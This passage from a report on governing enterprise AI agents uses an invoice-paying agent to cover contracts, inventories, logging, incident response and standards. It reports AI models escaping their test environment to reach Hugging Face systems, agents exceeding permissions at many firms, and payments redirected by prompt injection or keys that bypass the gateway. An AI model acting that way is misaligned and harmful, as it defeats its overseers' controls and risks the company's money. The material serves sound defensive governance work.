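The company remains responsible for a gateway on its own network even when a rented agent sends the requests. OpenAI, itself a provider, says only that responsibility for the platform "often shifts" to the platform's operator, so the contract has to specify who is responsible for what.

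APRA saw little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates or incident notification, and few firms had tested how they would replace a critical AI provider. A company that rents an invoice agent needs at least advance notice of a new model, prompt notice of incidents, a copy of the logs and a way to stop the agent at any hour. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the UK's privacy regulator also wants the parties to settle who is the controller and who is the processor at every layer of the service. The controller decides how and why to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

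If a provider won't agree, IMDA suggests looking for an alternative or narrowing the use. The pharmaceutical company MSD narrowed the use for all its suppliers by allowing agents built into rented software to act only inside that software by default. Under such a rule, an agent in a rented invoicing system could prepare Norvik's payment but couldn't send it to the bank.

### From inventory to retirement

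OpenAI recommends an inventory that records each agent's owner, business purpose, reachable systems and data, and possible actions. Keeping the inventory complete is difficult. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of the respondents, 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 82% figure doesn't show how many of the unknown agents could do damage. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the software company Strata, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry.

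ASD's ACSC and its partners advise comparing the registry with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key not listed. This catches an agent with its own key, but not a script that a clerk runs under Dana's login, because the script's requests look the same as Dana's to the payment system. The company can look for such scripts by checking, for example, the permissions staff have granted to outside applications or expense claims for AI subscriptions. If an unregistered agent can't move money or read sensitive records, giving its user a few weeks to register it is probably better than blocking it immediately, because staff who expect a ban have a reason to hide other agents.

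Before an agent goes live, its owner and the security team should both see the threat model and the test results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by DIGIT, says a company that can't understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions isn't ready to deploy it.

At admission, the company also decides how much the agent may do alone. The automation company Dayos, another of IMDA's cases, scored each type of IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent closes 60% of requests without an engineer, with regular audits of a sample. For another 30%, the agent finds the fault and an engineer approves the repair. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos puts password resets in the lowest-risk tier because they are reversible. That seems too lenient,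 since a thief who obtains a reset can use the account before anyone reverses it.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, released its coding agents in stages. In October 2025 it gave two of them to its own employees, for low-risk systems only and without access to MCP servers. Meanwhile it built central logging and a route to approved servers. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend the agents to other agencies, with contractors to follow. During the first stage, GovTech learned which safeguards got in the way and replaced a complicated local set-up with a simpler one. The invoice agent could be introduced in stages too, first preparing payments for Dana to submit, then paying invoices under €500 that match an order, and only later using its full €5,000 limit.

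Later changes can invalidate the original review. IMDA lists four triggers for a new one: technical changes such as a model update, changes in the business, worsening performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a light review for minor changes such as prompt refinements and a full one for a new model. But a small edit can have a large effect, as the change from "and" to "or" in the payment tool's description showed. Rerunning the agent's security tests after every change is safer, and takes little effort once they are automated. For a rented agent, the company should also run them on a schedule, in case the provider changes something without notice.

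Some rules will need exceptions. The €20,000 daily cap, for instance, is too low for the end of the year, when many suppliers expect payment at once:

```
exception    daily cap raised from €20,000 to €60,000
applies to   invoice agent, approved orders only
reason       year-end payments
approved by  finance director, after reading the list of payees
starts       30 December 2026, 08:00
ends         31 December 2026, 18:00
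```

The gateway should restore the old cap automatically at 18:00, because a calendar reminder would depend on someone being at work on New Year's Eve. If the department requests the same exception every month, the finance director should either re-estimate the blast radius and change the cap, or have the payments spread over more days.

Companies neglect retirement more than any other stage. Only 21% of the organisations in the Token survey had a formal process for it, and APRA found the same gap at large financial firms. Deleting the invoice agent's program would leave its service account, refresh tokens and schedule in place, and someone who found those credentials later could still use them to pay suppliers. The owner should have all three removed, then ask someone to check that the old credentials no longer work. The company has to keep the logs, because an auditor may ask about a payment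 years after the agent is retired.

### What to record, and what to leave out

In the Strata survey, only 28% of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments. OpenAI's minimum record covers who started the work, the agent and task, the relevant policy and context, the action and destination, any approvals, the decision and the result. For invoice 4417, the gateway could write:

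```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:02:14Z",
  "requested_by": "dana@company.example",
  "agent": "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent",
  "agent_version": "3.2",
  "task": "invoice-4417",
  "token": "tok-58213",
  "tool": "create_payment",
  "vendor": "Norvik",
  "account_ending": "7947",
  "amount_eur": 3200,
  "order": "PO-2291",
  "policy": "payments-v14",
  "human_approval": "not required",
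  "decision": "allowed",
  "result": "paid, bank reference 88103"
}
```

Suppose an auditor asks under whose authority the company made this payment. Dana requested it, and the token's serial number identifies the record of her delegation in the login system. Order PO-2291 shows which buyer approved the spending and when. Nobody approved the payment itself, because version 14 of the payment policy didn't require approval, and the policy's owner is responsible for that rule.

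The gateway should log refused calls too, since they may be the only sign of an attack that failed. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that agents shouldn't be able to write to the logs, and that a person should review any request to delete the logs.

OpenAI notes that the harness's records can help explain why an agent acted, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The reasoning can help an investigator find the line on an invoice that misled the agent, but it doesn't prove what anyone authorised.

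Recording every prompt would also mean keeping whatever staff type. In a survey by the login software company Okta (*AI Agents at Work 2026*), 36% of employees had shared HR-related information with AI tools, 29% had shared confidential company documents and 16% had shared login credentials. A complete prompt log would put all of this in one place, and a single stolen password might expose it. Among Trellix's respondents, 46% named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, making it the most common answer.

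OpenAI's approach is to keep references and decisions but log as little content as possible. The invoice is already in the company's archive, so the log needs only its number and a hash to show that nobody has altered it since. The record above also omits the prompt, but Dana's exact words may matter if the agent misread them. One compromise is to store prompts with passwords automatically removed, encrypt them, let investigators open them only for a named incident, and delete them after a fixed time. If a department compares payments with invoices only once a month, thirty days would be too short and sixty would be safer, because a theft on the first day might be discovered just as the thirty days run out.

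### When the agent does something wrong

OpenAI defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that causes an unauthorised effect, or plausibly could. A blocked payment to a thief's account is therefore an incident, even though no money moved. The four stages of the response are stop, contain, recover and learn.

Responders have to stop the agent and revoke its credentials in separate steps, because the harness runs the agent, while the login system and the payment server control whether its credentials still work.

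| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the invoice agent's process | New calls from that process | Sub-agents on other servers, and a thief's use of a copied credential |
| Revoke its credentials | New tokens, and old ones at services that check for revocation | Old tokens elsewhere until they expire, and work that needs no new access |
| Block `create_payment` at the gateway | Payments that go through the gateway | Reading invoices, sending emails and any payment made around the gateway |
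| Ask the bank to recall a payment | Perhaps the loss | Everything else |

Responders who only stop the agent's process may wrongly conclude that the danger has passed because the agent is inactive. If they revoke only the payments token, the agent can keep emailing supplier details using another token.

OpenAI advises removing the narrowest authority that is causing the harm, so that useful work can continue. The NCSC wants companies to be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. A company needs to be able to do both. If something goes wrong with a payment agent and nobody yet knows what, it is better to stop everything, then restore reading and reporting once they prove safe.

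Some containment can be automatic, but OpenAI would limit it to actions that people have approved in advance. Even approved actions can backfire. If the gateway suspended all payments after three mismatched account numbers, anyone could stop every payment by sending three forged invoices. Suspending payments only to the supplier concerned would avoid this.

In Trellix's survey, companies took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Those averages include incidents caused by careless and dishonest employees as well as by agents. An invoice agent making 60 payments of €5,000 an hour without the daily cap could pay out €4.5 million in those 15 hours. For a company with ordinary response times, the cap limits losses far more than slightly faster detection would.

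Recovery includes correcting anything the agent wrote, such as a false note in its memory that Norvik has changed banks. Otherwise the agent may repeat the mistake after the restart. The company should then add the forged invoice to the tests the agent must pass after every change.

### Drills and measures for the board

OpenAI recommends that companies run drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For the invoice agent, someone could give the night-shift responder a test copy that is paying the wrong account and time how long it takes for every service to refuse its token. The department should also pay a day's invoices by hand as a drill. APRA expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations, and IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills as agents take over their work.

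Boards need figures they can question. In Trellix's survey, 74% of CISOs said their board didn't clearly understand insider risk, and APRA found boards relying too heavily on presentations by vendors. A quarterly report might contain these invented figures:

| Measure | Result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | 48 of 60 | Leaving out the ten that nobody had registered would give 48 of 50 |
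| Time to revoke | 6 minutes at the slowest service | An average would hide that service |
| False-denial rate | 141 of 3,000 legitimate calls (4.7%) | It falls if staff take blocked work to another tool |
| Payments that a reviewer changed or refused | 1 of 60 | The agent may be accurate, or the reviewers may have stopped reading |
| Most the agent can pay before a person decides again | €20,000 | It leaves out harm other than lost money |

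To measure the false-denial rate, someone has to read a sample of refusals, because the gateway can't detect which ones were mistakes. IMDA also suggests tracking how long reviewers take. If they approve 59 payments in four seconds each, the refusal rate is probably low because they aren't checking the payments properly.

### How far to widen an agent's authority

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". OpenAI would let a company expand an agent's capabilities as evidence builds that the limits on the agent work, and gives an agent that pays invoices as one example.

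The two positions differ less than they seem to. The agencies' guidance also recommends widening access and autonomy in phases. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of ASD's ACSC, wrote that autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". OpenAI wants an independent check before an agent sends funds. Both the agencies and OpenAI would start the invoice agent on a small, well-defined task.

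The agencies and OpenAI disagree about what has to mature before companies go further with agents. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards improve across the field, the agencies want companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. A company can't meet that condition by testing its own agent. OpenAI, however, treats a company's evidence about its own controls as a reason to go further. It also warns that overly restrictive controls can push staff towards tools that nobody governs. Their incentives differ too, since OpenAI earns money when companies use more agents, while the agencies are more likely to be blamed for a breach than for delays in a company's work.

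The July statement followed an incident at OpenAI. The company was testing its models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards off when the models used a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment. They then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate stresses that these weren't normal deployment conditions. The incident is still a reason not to rely on any single barrier, since even the models' developer misjudged what would contain them.

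Some companies already use agents for riskier and more sensitive work than the agencies advise. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses one to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the HR director issues a credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and keeps salaries and bank details out of the agent's context. This is a good design, but the company's account in IMDA's framework includes no figures for errors or attempted attacks.

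The agencies' best argument is that many companies enforce no limits on their agents, so they have none to gather evidence about. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey of 445 professionals commissioned by the security company Zenity, reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. In the Token survey, only 11% of respondents automatically block actions that exceed an agent's scope, while 24% require just a log entry. Companies without enforced limits should follow the agencies' advice as written.

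The advice is too coarse for a company that enforces its limits outside the model, because "payments" covers both €3,200 to a known account for an approved order and any sum to an account number in an email. Such a company could reasonably widen an agent's authority, but a clean record alone is weak evidence for doing so. If the invoice agent makes 400 payments in a month without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or three wrong payments a month, at the usual 95% confidence. After a clean year of 4,800 payments, it could still be about three wrong payments a year. If nobody tried to steal money through the agent during that time, neither record shows how it would handle an attempt.

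Before widening the grant, the company should be able to show that:

1. the logs cover enough payments to estimate the rate of honest mistakes, and the owner accepts what those would cost at the new limit;
2. testers who know the rules, and can try again after each refusal, have failed to redirect money, according to the payment system's own records;
3. in a drill, staff stopped the agent and revoked its access before the loss passed an agreed sum;
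4. the model, tools and rules are still the ones it tested;
5. it has written down which failures would narrow the grant again, as the agencies' advice on rolling back autonomy implies.

The error record matters most in deciding whether to stop reviewing routine payments, and the attack tests in deciding whether to raise the daily cap, which exists mainly to limit theft. Neither would justify letting the agent renew subscriptions on its own, because the gateway has no record of whether the company wants them.

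## Standards and laws that bear on the framework

A customer who wants to know whether the invoice agent is secure will probably ask which framework the company follows. The answer can mislead, because people use "framework" for at least four kinds of document. A risk list describes what can go wrong. A control catalogue lists safeguards that an organisation can select and have assessed. A technical specification defines how software must behave so that different products work together. A binding rule creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce.

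| Kind | Example | A company can claim | It can't claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | OWASP's agentic Top 10 | That it considered every entry | That it is "OWASP compliant" |
| Control catalogue | NIST's SP 800-53 | That it has certain controls, and who assessed them | That those controls are enough for its agents |
| Technical specification | The Model Context Protocol | That its software implements a given version | That the rules running on that software are good ones |
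| Binding rule | The EU AI Act | That it meets its duties, or that they don't apply | That nobody can redirect its payments |

Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* maps the company's agent governance toolkit to OWASP's risks, with a disclaimer that the mapping is an internal self-assessment and not a certification or outside audit. It lists eleven risks, one more than OWASP's Top 10, so customers should ask which version of the list a mapping uses.

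### What NIST has published so far

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, covers voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, support for open protocols, and research into agent authentication and security testing. It is a programme of work, so companies have nothing in it to comply with yet. NIST has continued its identity work with a blog series that includes Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

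NIST's report AI 800-5, by Riggs and colleagues, summarises what respondents to its January questions wanted from government: guidance on implementation, help with sharing information, and promotion of standards. Wallsten and Oh Lam found more specific requests in the filings. Respondents often asked for a deterministic layer that enforces policy, narrowly scoped credentials and least privilege across tools, as well as additions to existing frameworks. Some respondents cited adaptive attacks that had bypassed defences more than 90% of the time, and rejected the model's own refusals as a control. A trade group for app developers asked NIST not to assume that everyone has the capacity of a giant cloud company, because that could shut out small developers.

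The addition many respondents wanted is an overlay, which adapts a control catalogue to one kind of system. The catalogue here is NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). NIST proposes five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. It originally aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. But according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, the only overlay text available is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. NIST has not issued either agent overlay, so a supplier cannot yet validly claim to meet one.

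The project's new name comes from an executive order dated 29 September 2026, which requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Anyone searching for current NIST documents needs to use both terms.

Two other documents from the autumn impose no requirements. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft agent-focused taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, with comments open until 18 December. It is mainly a list of risks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and says they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

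The second document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that violate its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or an adversary. An unrequested subscription renewal might qualify, but a payment redirected by a prompt injection would not. A company that copied this definition into its incident procedure would leave out prompt injection, the attack it is most worried about. OpenAI's broader definition covers both cases.

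### The Agent Control Standard

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, now at version 0.1, is a technical specification that defines the hooks an agent platform should offer and how policies act through them. A hook is a point at which outside software can inspect an action and stop it. For the invoice agent, a hook just before `create_payment` runs would pass the proposed call to the company's payment policy. The company would still have to write that policy, including the rule that compares the account with the vendor record, but it should be able to keep it after moving to another platform that supports the standard.

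The standard also covers event tracing, using two existing formats. OpenTelemetry records what software does step by step, and OCSF (the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework) gives security events a common structure. Tracing alone wouldn't stop a payment. NHIMG, which specialises in software identities, points out that governance becomes "logging after the fact" unless actions are intercepted before they run.

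The third part is the agent bill of materials, an inventory of an agent's components that changes when they do. In plain form, the invoice agent's might read:

```
agent     invoice agent, version 3.2
model     name and version
tools     read_invoice, lookup_vendor, create_payment, send_email
          (each with its version and the pin of its description)
memory    none
sources   invoice archive, supplier directory
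```

NHIMG recommends comparing the inventory with the models, tools, memory and sources in use during a session. If the live agent had a fifth, unlisted tool, someone would have to explain it. The inventory can't show that the four listed tools are safe, and an update that lets `lookup_vendor` edit records would look like any other version change.

A launch statement carried by the trade publication CIO Influence describes the standard as the layer that translates regulatory requirements into technical controls. That is a reasonable aim, but following version 0.1 doesn't give a company any special standing with a regulator. Microsoft has also published an Agent Control Specification, likewise abbreviated ACS, which defines eight interception points and what happens when a check itself fails. A supplier that advertises "ACS support" should say which one it means.

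### Catalogues and certificates

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, version 1.1, is a control catalogue with 247 objectives. Unlike SP 800-53, it is specific to AI. It covers companies that build models as well as those that use them, so many objectives will not apply to a company that rents its model. A score such as "230 of 247" is of little use without a list of the 17 missing objectives, because one of them could be the control over who may make payments.

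ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to place among the four kinds because it is a standard for managing AI rather than building it. A company that follows it assesses its AI risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An outside body can certify the result, which makes the standard attractive in sales negotiations. But the certificate covers only a stated scope, so a company could certify the department that runs its customer chatbot and leave out the invoice agent. Obsidian Security, which sells monitoring software, calls the standard abstract and says it has no requirements for run-time visibility. The second criticism seems too harsh, since the standard's annex includes a control on event logs, but a company could satisfy that control by logging an agent's payments without ever blocking one.

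Singapore's agentic framework, the source of several of the company examples on governance, is voluntary guidance. A company can say it used the framework to decide who approves what, but the framework sets no compliance threshold that the company could claim to have met.

### Which duties bind a company

None of these documents binds an ordinary private company by itself. SP 800-53 is mandatory for US federal agencies and applies to private companies mainly through government contracts. A company may also be liable if it promises a customer that it will follow a voluntary standard and then doesn't.

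The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties depend on what a system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applicants' CVs and scoring people's credit. Paying approved supplier invoices isn't among its examples, so the invoice agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, however much money it can move.

That could change if the company gave its records of how long managers take to approve payments to an AI system that rated the managers' performance. That system would probably count as high-risk, because the Act covers tools for managing workers. A spreadsheet that calculated the average approval time would not be an AI system.

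The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Many older guides therefore give the wrong dates for these duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy |
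| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

High-risk systems in use before the relevant date generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company with a recruitment agent shouldn't rely on this exemption for long, since a new model or set of tools might count as such a change.

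For the invoice agent, the clearest current duty is AI literacy. The July amendment softened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. One useful measure would be training managers to look for recent changes of bank account. If the agent writes to people directly, the Act may also require the company to tell them they are dealing with an AI system.

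A company's duties under the AI Act also depend on its role. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service as well as to those that sell one. A company that builds its own agent around a rented model may therefore be a provider of that agent, with more duties than a company that only uses a finished product.

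The July regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that define which systems an assessment body is competent to examine. The code creates no duty for companies that use agents.

Data protection law already applies to agents, whether or not they appear on a high-risk list. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk whenever a company handles personal data. If the invoice agent emails a self-employed electrician's bank details to a stranger, the company may have to report a breach to the regulator. Leaking the account number of Norvik, a company, may help a thief just as much but probably isn't a personal data breach. The GDPR also covers personal data in the prompt logs.

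Some sectors have stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and payment firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risk, test their systems, report major incidents and include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers. A manufacturer that runs an invoice agent isn't covered, although its bank is. A separate rule has required banks in the euro area since October 2025 to check whether a payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. The warning could expose an altered invoice if the payment software shows it to a person or blocks the payment, but it loses most of its value if the agent can dismiss it alone.

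### One control, mapped to each document

Suppose the company wants credit for a single control, in which software outside the model checks the order, the account and Dana's task before each `create_payment` call runs. The table shows where this control fits in each document and what evidence should satisfy a careful auditor.

| Document | Relevant part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | ASI02, tool misuse; ASI03, privilege abuse | The threat model entries that lead to this control |
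| SP 800-53 | AC-3, access enforcement | A refused payment to a wrong account, confirmed in the bank's records |
| SP 800-53 | CM-3, change control; SA-11, developer testing | The approval of the current payment policy, and test results for that version |
| AI Controls Matrix | Identity and access management | A task grant, and a sample of calls compared with it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Clause 6.1.3, risk treatment; clause 9.2, internal audit | The treatment plan, and an audit report on an unannounced forged invoice |
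| Agent Control Standard | The hook before a tool runs; event tracing | A trace in which the decision comes before the payment |
| EU AI Act | No high-risk clause for the agent's present use | A dated note that states the agent's purpose and why it isn't high-risk |
| GDPR | Article 32, security of processing | A risk assessment and tests for records about individuals |
| DORA, if the company is a bank | Article 9, protection and prevention | The access policy, and results of resilience tests |

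One forged invoice can supply evidence for several rows by showing that the gateway refused a bad call, that the refusal was logged and that no money was paid out. The log of an ordinary payment is weaker evidence, because it would look much the same if the gateway approved everything.

The entry for AC-3 leaves out a disagreement about where the control belongs. Open Security Architecture, which publishes reusable security designs, applies AC-3 to agents by requiring each tool to enforce its own access rules instead of trusting the permissions an agent claims. On that reading, a gateway isn't enough, and the payment server must also refuse calls that lack proper authority. An auditor can test this by sending a payment request to the server directly, bypassing the gateway. The company should ask for this test even if the auditor doesn't, since it is the quickest way to learn whether anyone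 can get around the gateway.

### Whether conformity shows security

Suppliers often present a certificate or a completed mapping as proof that an agent is secure. The claim has some merit, because a company that has prepared for an audit will at least have found its agents, named their owners and written down its rules. Many companies haven't done any of that.

A documented control can still be bypassed. Suppose the gateway checks and logs every payment it receives, and the policy is well written. But two years ago, another team gave a month-end script its own key to the payment server, and the invoice agent's new code tool can read the file that holds the key. A payment made with that key never reaches the gateway. An auditor who reads the policy, interviews its owner and samples the gateway's log will find nothing wrong, because the log contains only payments that went through the check.

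Defenders of audits can reply that this auditor did a poor job. NIST SP 800-53 distinguishes the strength of a control from assurance, the measure of confidence in that control. NIST's companion guide for assessors lists testing as a method, alongside examining documents and interviewing staff. Some regulators require testing. CPS 234, Australia's information security standard for banks and insurers, requires them to run a systematic programme to test whether their controls work. Customers can put the same requirement in a contract.

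The reply is correct but incomplete, because the choice of test matters. If an auditor takes 60 payments from the bank's records and finds a gateway decision for each one, the true share of payments that bypassed the gateway could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. With 400 payments a month, that would be 20 a month. A better test is to match every payment in the bank's records to a decision in the gateway's log, which a simple program can do for a whole year. Matching can reveal only bypasses that someone has already used, so a tester also has to look for other keys and try them to find the unused ones.

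Tests of normal operation can also miss what happens when the check breaks. Microsoft's specification covers fail-closed handling, which blocks an action when its policy check breaks. An auditor can switch off the policy software in a test system and submit a valid payment. If the payment goes through, the control stops working whenever that software crashes, and someone who can overload the software can disable the control.

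No audit of the payment check will catch a falsified supplier directory. That takes a different test, such as having someone call the clerk who maintains supplier records and pretend to be Norvik. The scope of an audit therefore deserves as much attention as its result. An audit that covers only the agent and its gateway leaves out the people who maintain the records the gateway relies on.

Audit results also go out of date. An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, while the invoice agent's model or tools may change every month. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't create a presumption that a system complies with the EU's AI Act. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act presumes high-risk systems comply if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards published for that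 purpose in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of these standards. By October, the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, but following it doesn't show whether a particular agent can pay the wrong account. A customer who wants to know that should ask for the dated results of the forged-invoice test, the version of the agent tested, and proof that the company has run the test again since the agent last changed.
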